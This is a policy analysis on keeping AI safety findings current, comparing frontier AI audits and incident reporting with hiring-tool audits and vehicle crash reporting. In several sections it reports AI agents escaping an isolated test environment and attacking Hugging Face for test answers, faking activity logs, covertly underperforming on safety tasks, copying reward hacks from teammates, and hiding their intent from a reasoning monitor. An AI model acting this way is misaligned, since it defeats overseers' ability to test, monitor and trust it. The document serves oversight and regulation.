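Prices matter too, since some dangers are tolerable only because they are expensive to bring about. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

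A legislator can use such a rate to estimate how long a finding will last. If a danger becomes serious once it is m times cheaper, and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the finding lasts

t = ln m / ln r years.

Suppose testers conclude that a model could help with a certain attack, but only with $1 million of computing, and that criminals would pay up to $100,000. Then m is 10, and if r is 13, the reassurance lasts about 11 months. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, by about 75-fold a year. At that rate, the reassurance lasts little more than six months, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois could come too late. These estimates are rough because Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

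### New abilities and misleading tests

Evidence from earlier tests becomes outdated when a model gains an ability that testers previously had no reason to cover. For a chatbot that only answers questions, testers can concentrate on harmful answers. Once a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, it can also cause harm through its actions, and a good result on tests for harmful answers is little evidence of how safely it acts.

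Rising capability can also defeat the precautions around a test. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had confined its models to an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. If the same environment had held earlier models, that may only have been because they were too weak to get out. OpenAI may also have built the environment badly. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed its quality among the facts outsiders still needed.

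Any reassurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities will stop holding as those capabilities grow. For example, METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited.

Models may also behave differently in tests and in use, and a developer can cause this by training a model against the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier research on a monitor that could initially detect cheating on programming tasks by reading models' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard against it, the agents kept cheating but their written reasoning no longer revealed the intent, so the monitor became unreliable.

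Results for one model version are weak evidence about the next, even when the next one does better. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. A rule based on the 48% figure would have been out of date within months. GPT-6 Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks.

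### Agents that see one another's work

A finding about one agent may not hold for a group of them. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned whatever the wrong test expected.

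In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, the results were:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, in a team's first round | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
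| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A pilot that tested agents one at a time would have found the 7% cheating rate and predicted about one cheat in a team of 16. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, a better prediction would have been 15 of the 16.

Vaid traced the jump from 7% to 33% to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so the number of agents wasn't the direct cause. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated, as did 2 of 159 in teams of 256. But a larger team is more likely to have a first cheat, which other agents can then copy. If each of 256 agents independently cheats at the 2-in-159 rate, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − (157/159)^256, or about 96%.

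Vaid also planted a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Many oversight rules rely on someone catching bad work, so the most important result for a legislator is that catching it was often not enough. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still broke the rule. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before anyone accepted the cheat. In one experiment,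 20% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 82% when the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the experiments are strong evidence that testing agents singly can miss a failure that appears when the same model works in a group, even without retraining.

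### Models that outsiders can't examine yet

Outside testers often lack access to the most capable models in use. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use new models internally before releasing them, so a company's internal models will usually be more capable than the ones it sells. Developers may also run them with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that normally block risky cyber activity switched off. Arnold and Llerena think the gap between internal and released models could widen if developers hold back models with dangerous abilities or use them to speed up their own research.

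Testing takes time even when the developer cooperates. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and some notable models get no estimate because its capacity is limited. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before the model's release, using ordinary programming access and some information from the company. When METR posted the summary on 9 November, it already referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

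METR had better access, but the public couldn't see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Outsiders therefore get a recent judgement from someone who saw the evidence, but they can't easily check whether it still applies a few months later.

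Legal thresholds also become outdated. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but better methods can produce the same ability with fewer. If a dangerous ability took 10^26 operations today and that number halved every year (an invented rate), a developer could reach it in two years with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the law wouldn't cover the model. Cheaper chips would also bring more unremarkable models above the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude those models but miss more of the dangerous ones that were trained efficiently, while lowering it would do the opposite.

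California's $500 million revenue threshold has a different weakness. A model used only internally may earn nothing, and a well-funded laboratory could build a dangerous one before it has many customers. As prices fall, smaller companies may also be able to offer abilities that only the largest could once afford.

Brundage and colleagues use a relative definition that covers models up to a year behind the state of the art, so it keeps up with progress. But a model drops out when rivals improve, even though it is as dangerous as before and probably cheaper to match. The computing threshold is still useful as a first filter, but a regulator would also need the power to add models below it that show dangerous abilities in tests, and to keep older models covered.

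### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach validity conditions to their findings, meaning the assumptions under which each one holds. If a key assumption stopped being true, the finding would lapse automatically. Readers could then tell whether an earlier audit still applies to a newer model.

Suppose an auditor runs 300 attempts in which an agent could attack computers outside its authorised target, and it never does. By the rule of three, the auditor can put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The finding might read: "As tested in January, version 4 goes beyond its authorised target in fewer than 1% of attempts." The auditor could attach these conditions:

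| The finding holds while | It lapses when |
|---|---|
| The model and safeguards are those of version 4 | The developer retrains the model or changes a safeguard |
| The agent works alone | It can read other agents' work |
| It has only the tools used in the test | The developer adds a tool, such as internet access |
| Each attempt uses no more than $100 of computing at January prices | The budget rises, or $100 buys three times as much work |
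| The finding is less than six months old | 1 July arrives |

If prices fell 13-fold a year, $100 would buy three times as much work after about five months, slightly before the time limit. If the developer lets 16 agents share a record of their work in March, the finding lapses immediately for that use but still holds for agents working alone.

Developers can ignore a lapse unless it has a consequence. The law could require the developer to suspend the new use until somebody tests it, or allow a short period for retesting if the possible harm is small. Developers would also have to log changes to their models and let auditors inspect the logs, because outsiders can't see most changes.

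Repeating a full audit after every update would quickly overwhelm the few hundred people who do this work full-time. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the type of check on how quickly the thing being checked changes. Automated systems would monitor a model's behaviour continuously, major releases and serious incidents would trigger a review, and auditors would periodically examine slower-changing matters such as governance.

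Validity conditions can only include what somebody has thought of. Before Vaid's experiments, few auditors would have listed "the instructions don't explain how work gets accepted", yet adding one sentence of explanation raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 to 30 out of 68. A fixed expiry date forces a new test even when no listed condition has changed, but this helps only if the new test does more than repeat the old one.

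### Whether organisational lessons last longer

Some lessons may still hold as AI becomes more capable, because they concern people. A company needs to decide who must approve a release, who may stop one, and whether either person's pay or career depends on saying yes. Boeing employees feared reporting safety concerns because of how their managers behaved, and auditors in Gujarat became more honest when the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them. Neither result depended on how capable a machine was. Brundage and colleagues also treat governance and safety culture as slow-moving.

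This is the best argument for borrowing from older fields, and it's largely right about motives. A safety officer who can't refuse a launch without losing a bonus is a weak safeguard in any industry. Evidence about safety officers' independence and authority to stop work should therefore need replacing less often than a pilot's test scores, and a legislator can rely on it more.

But the details of such rules depend on capability. Even an excellent procedure for stopping releases would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because they acted during an internal test, when there was no release to stop. The same officer would have needed to approve the test itself, including the decision to switch off the filters.

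If capabilities advance twice as fast, a committee that meets every three months has twice as much change to review at each meeting. If AI agents write most of the code and prepare the safety evidence, the person who signs off has to judge work that few people have read. The legislator can copy the principle that someone independent must be able to say no, but should require that person's approval before risky internal use as well as before release. The approval should expire when the findings behind it do.

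## Applying audit lessons from hiring tools to frontier developers

New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the rule, Local Law 144, as the first in the world to make companies conduct and publish such audits of commercial products. The law has produced few audits and no good evidence of fairer hiring, but researchers and state auditors have documented in unusual detail what it lacked. That record makes it a useful case for the legislator to test against the five checks.

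### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

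The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial groups. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out the share of each group that it selects. If it only scores them, the auditor works out the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's rate ÷ highest rate of any group

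*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that considers 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool just meets their rule of thumb.

Now suppose that another 20 women applied, that none of them stated her sex, and that the tool rejected them all. The auditor leaves them out, and the published ratio is still 0.8. In fact the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, a rate of 0.33, which makes the true ratio 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20, the true ratio would have been 1.0. In general, if x applicants have no recorded group, a group's true rate lies between

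selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x).

Here, 20 missing records are enough to hide either a clear warning sign or perfect equality. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they studied lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. If they all belonged to one group and the tool rejected them, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers think this worst case unlikely. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

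Under Local Law 144, auditors must report how many applicants they left out, but they don't have to estimate how much those applicants could change the result. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 every year without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking the city's anti-discrimination law, which a different agency enforces.

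### What the published audits show

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

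That gap doesn't prove that nearly all of these companies are breaking the law. Some may not hire in New York, and the researchers probably missed some audits. In addition, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit if it decides that its managers give interviews as much weight as the software.

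Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. Suppose 1,000 employers in a city use hiring software and 20 publish audits. Compliance is 100% if the law covers only those 20, but 4% if it covers 500 employers, including those 20. The public record would be the same in both cases, so the enforcer couldn't tell them apart without inspecting how the other 980 use their software.

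Some of the published audits couldn't have revealed much. About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors had filled in the test data with random scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably share some underlying results.

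More encouragingly, some employers published unflattering numbers. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. But these employers had all chosen to publish, so their candour is a poor guide to the behaviour of those that hadn't.

This evidence doesn't show whether the law made hiring fairer. The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool improved or because the applicants were different. Local Law 144 therefore fails the second check, on internal validity, because there is no demonstrated success to copy. It is useful instead as evidence about the conditions an audit law needs.

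### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". The city department mostly waited for complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The city might have successfully disputed some, but even if half were dismissed, the department would have missed most of the rest. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

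Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list incomplete documentation among the failings. They write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the busiest auditors under the law and gains if the city enforces it more strictly. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so its enforcement record may improve.

Weak enforcement was a bigger problem than small fines. A violation that lasted a year could cost an employer up to $547,500, and after two years the total could pass the $1 million maximum in California's frontier law. But if the department catches only one violation in 17, the expected cost of a year-long violation falls to about $32,000. An employer that publishes nothing may be even less likely to be caught. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement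 action.

### What a frontier audit would examine

An auditor under Local Law 144 calculates ratios for one tool. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a far broader audit for frontier developers. The auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims, then compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover internal deployment, protection against theft and how the company makes safety decisions.

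Audits of this kind can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor can judge | Access and reliance on the company | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
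| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | The deepest access | Not yet feasible |

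Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to see a model's internals, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and the company's governance records. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes the regulator would get the full report.

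The levels help the legislator judge how far to trust a favourable audit. Only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit. A law that requires audits today can therefore make it harder for a developer to mislead the public, but a developer could still get a favourable audit by deceiving the auditor.

### Audits in the state frontier laws

California's two attempts to require audits of frontier developers both failed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and lawmakers removed the audit requirement from SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed and wasn't what limited the bill. His remark about SB 53 doesn't mention audits, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic fought to keep them.

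New York's law doesn't require annual independent audits either. Until the Illinois audits begin, the best evidence about how frontier audits might work comes from examinations that developers have agreed to.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is low. One of the eight main claims behind this argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, each of which concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

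Four modest arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A model that can detect when it is being tested might undermine several of them at once, and Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its analysis. An auditor of the claim has to judge how independent the four arguments are, and no calculation like the impact ratio can settle that.

METR's reviewers agreed in October 2026 that the risk was probably low. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence would lead readers to believe.

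The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their own work as "relatively lightweight", which puts it near the bottom of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after hearing its comments. METR had also published an unfavourable verdict on an earlier Anthropic report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of AI automating research was very low.

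Anthropic deserves credit for letting such criticism appear, but a right of veto still weakens every review written under it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews of various developers, four of them critical, and the developers block half of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, two of them critical, so the critical share appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. A developer can have a similar effect by withdrawing before a review is finished. Any company in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Unless somebody discloses a blocked or abandoned review, outsiders can learn no more from its absence than from a missing hiring audit.

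METR obtained better terms for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic provided extensive non-public data and let METR disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so better access may not be the only reason for the extra finding. Access also doesn't settle every dispute, since METR says in a companion assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

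### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Better evidence about access comes from an investigation in which the same people received more data as it went on. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

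The 18-day window that OpenAI set ran from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the window. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository that day, but the investigators weren't allowed to check this.

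The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. Most were about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would need another source to learn whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI was generous within those limits. It invited the investigators back twice, so they spent six days on site instead of two. They started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which covered most of the agents involved.

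METR says its understanding deepened substantially with each return visit. For example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name. If they had published after the first two days, their account of who organised the work might have included that mistake.

They still couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

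OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

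The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have considerably more access, including the ability to search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the data and retrain the model to find out which parts caused the behaviour.

### Lessons that carry over

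New York's experience suggests that a law shouldn't let companies decide privately whether it covers them. This lesson also applies to frontier developers, and their regulator can follow it more easily than the city could. If a state publishes a list of six covered developers and receives five audits, everyone can see that one is missing.

But null compliance could occur again within a developer. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, and usually only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used to train the model. If no audit mentions the model, it might be below the legal threshold or the company might have concealed it. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to declare every model near the threshold, explain any exemption they claim, and let the auditor check the explanation against computing records.

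Public registers would also be useful for frontier audits, but for a different reason. Gerchick and colleagues want the enforcing agency to keep all hiring audits in one place, partly because the audits took so long to find and partly because some employers overwrote old audits with new ones. A handful of frontier audits a year would be easy to find without a register, but readers would still need one to see old versions and to learn about audits that never appeared.

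A register of frontier model audits should list each audit when it begins, so that the entry remains if the company later withdraws. The entry could give the audit's scope, the assurance level and any right the company has to change or block the report. Publishing the full report could help attackers or competitors, so the register might hold only a summary while the regulator keeps the complete text.

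The evidence that **access** improves audits is stronger for frontier AI than for hiring. Local Law 144 doesn't specify what an auditor may see, and auditors have told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed. At Anthropic, the reviewers changed their opinion of the company's monitoring after seeing non-public examples, and at OpenAI, more data allowed the investigators to correct their mistakes. Neither case was a controlled experiment, but both suggest that more information leads to a better report.

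Access is also riskier at the frontier, because a developer can't recall a stolen model. Gerchick and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to let auditors run any tests they like through a remote connection without seeing the model's numerical parameters. This would help with questions about the model's behaviour, but auditors need documents and interviews to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

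Developers might object that compulsory inspection would make staff more guarded. The nine OpenAI researchers METR interviewed in some depth were helpful, and they might have said less to someone with the power to penalise their employer. But voluntary access let OpenAI exclude the question of its safeguards. A law can guarantee every auditor a minimum level of access while leaving companies free to offer more.

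Enforcement matters in both settings, but the main difficulty differs. New York City's department struggled to find out which employers were breaking the law. A frontier regulator would quickly notice a missing audit but might not recognise a bad one. The city's staff overlooked most of the problems in audits that consisted largely of ratios, and a state office with similar skills would probably do worse with arguments like Anthropic's eight claims.

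Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The legislator could also copy the Comptroller's method by having a second team review a sample of the audits the regulator has approved. If the regulator found one problem and the second team found 17, the state would know within a year that its enforcement wasn't working.

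Waiting for complaints would work even worse for frontier models than for hiring tools. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and may suspect the software. Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer would know that an internal model had evaded its controls, so most complaints would have to come from employees.

### Lessons that fail

Local Law 144 relies on a single fixed metric, but even in hiring, that metric doesn't make audits very simple or comparable. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

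An impact ratio based on the median score can also hide disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and they are 70 men and 30 women, the interview rates are 7% and 3% and the ratio is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores because employers set their own cut-offs.

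There is no agreement on what to measure in frontier models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. A law that required a minimum score on these tests would give developers a reason to train for the score.

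Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, goes further and worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This seems right about loss of control, where a phrase like "somewhat unlikely" is too vague for an auditor to test. It is less convincing about ordinary conduct, because an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, kept its logs and followed its own procedure before using a model internally.

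Dropping all fixed measurements would be a mistake too, because repeat checks like those in Gujarat need something to measure. A frontier audit should require more than one good result to pass, and it should include some tests that a second team can rerun and others that the auditor chooses and the developer doesn't know in advance.

Auditing one tool in isolation also fails, and it was already failing in hiring. Employers often use several tools in sequence, along with human managers. If two tools each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, each will pass a separate audit under the four-fifths rule. But a woman who has to get past both has only about 72% of a man's chance (0.85 × 0.85), which is below the rule's 80% threshold.

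The parts of a frontier system can combine in worse ways. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through a shared software repository, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that might have stopped them. Neither testing a single agent nor routinely inspecting the repository would have revealed the danger. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion drawn from judging the whole by one part, and they want auditors to examine the developer as an organisation.

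Such an audit is much harder than calculating a set of ratios, and few people are qualified to do it. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept that individual audits may focus on particular areas, as long as the audits together cover everything. The regulator then has to keep track of which parts of each developer no auditor has examined, because a developer with five favourable reports on its models may never have had its internal use of them audited.

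## Applying incident-reporting lessons from cars and medical devices

Auditors visit at intervals, so a state also needs a way to learn of failures that happen between visits. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain incidents. Regulators of cars, medical devices and aircraft have run similar schemes for years, and their records show where such schemes tend to fail.

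### From an event to a change in practice

An incident report prevents nothing by itself. For a reporting scheme to reduce harm, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the event.
2. The event meets the scheme's definition of an incident.
3. The company or person responsible reports it accurately and in time.
4. An analyst works out the cause and checks whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.
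5. Somebody changes a product, a procedure or a rule.

As an illustration, suppose each of the five steps works for 80% of the events that reach it. Only about 33% of events (0.8^5) would then lead to a change. If the definition leaves out a type of event, no events of that type lead to a change, however well the other four steps work.

Some evidence suggests that the whole chain can work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting schemes in nine US industries. It cites a study which found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints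 about breaches fell by 13.1%. Researchers could measure these effects only because identity theft is common enough to count.

### Crash reports from automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current deadlines:

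| What happened | Which systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Both | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Automated driving only | Five days |
| Lesser property damage, except most minor cases where another vehicle hit the automated one | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
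| The company learned something important about a crash it had already reported | Both | 15th of the next month |

The order named 106 companies in May 2026. Unlike employers in New York City, a company on the list can't decide privately that the rule doesn't apply to it. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of a crash, and an unconfirmed allegation in a lawsuit or a newspaper counts as notice. When commenters asked for somebody to verify reports first, NHTSA refused because it wants the reports while the evidence is fresh.

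The scheme takes little staff time. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, at roughly two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, or about ten people working full-time, spread across more than a hundred companies. NHTSA says that the reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations, but it does not estimate how many crashes those investigations prevented.

Crash reports are a poor way to compare companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to say how far their vehicles drove, and that those with better data connections may report more crashes because they hear of more. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes and it learns of 90, while another's have 150 and it learns of 30. The first company reports three times as many crashes, although its cars had a third fewer. A frontier developer that monitors its models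 closely could likewise look worse than a careless rival.

NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, meaning events that did little or no harm but showed how serious harm could occur. It said these reports would add to the burden on industry.

### What Cruise left out of its reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

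Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but the part showing the dragging didn't play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise's written report that day and its follow-up report eight days later also left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise had given the agency a copy of the video before filing the first report. Cruise didn't correct the written account until 3 November.

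Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. California had already revoked the company's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes.

In this case the company noticed the event, the definition covered it and the report arrived on time, but the report was misleading, as the video proved. A frontier AI regulator would need equivalent evidence, so developers should have to preserve the raw records of an incident as well as describe it. Unlike a car's camera footage, those records also need protection from the system they describe. Mission Local reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers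 should store logs where their agents can't edit them.

The consent order also required information missing from ordinary crash reports. For two years, Cruise had to tell NHTSA every 90 days how many miles its cars had driven, what software it had changed and which traffic laws its cars had broken. A regulator of frontier models could ask for this sort of context from the start because it would have so few companies to oversee.

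### California's action on Waymo's near misses

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of events that NHTSA's order would not have required anyone to report. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, and Waymo says its cars didn't hit anyone or anything when they entered a construction closure and tried to pass highway patrol vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still found an "imminent hazard to public safety". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction incident to 5 November, six days before the ban.

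These near misses were hard to hide because construction workers and patrol officers were on the road. Another driver also took a widely shared video of the patrol incident, which Paoletto (2026) mentions in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The state could also make Waymo prove that it had fixed the problem. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

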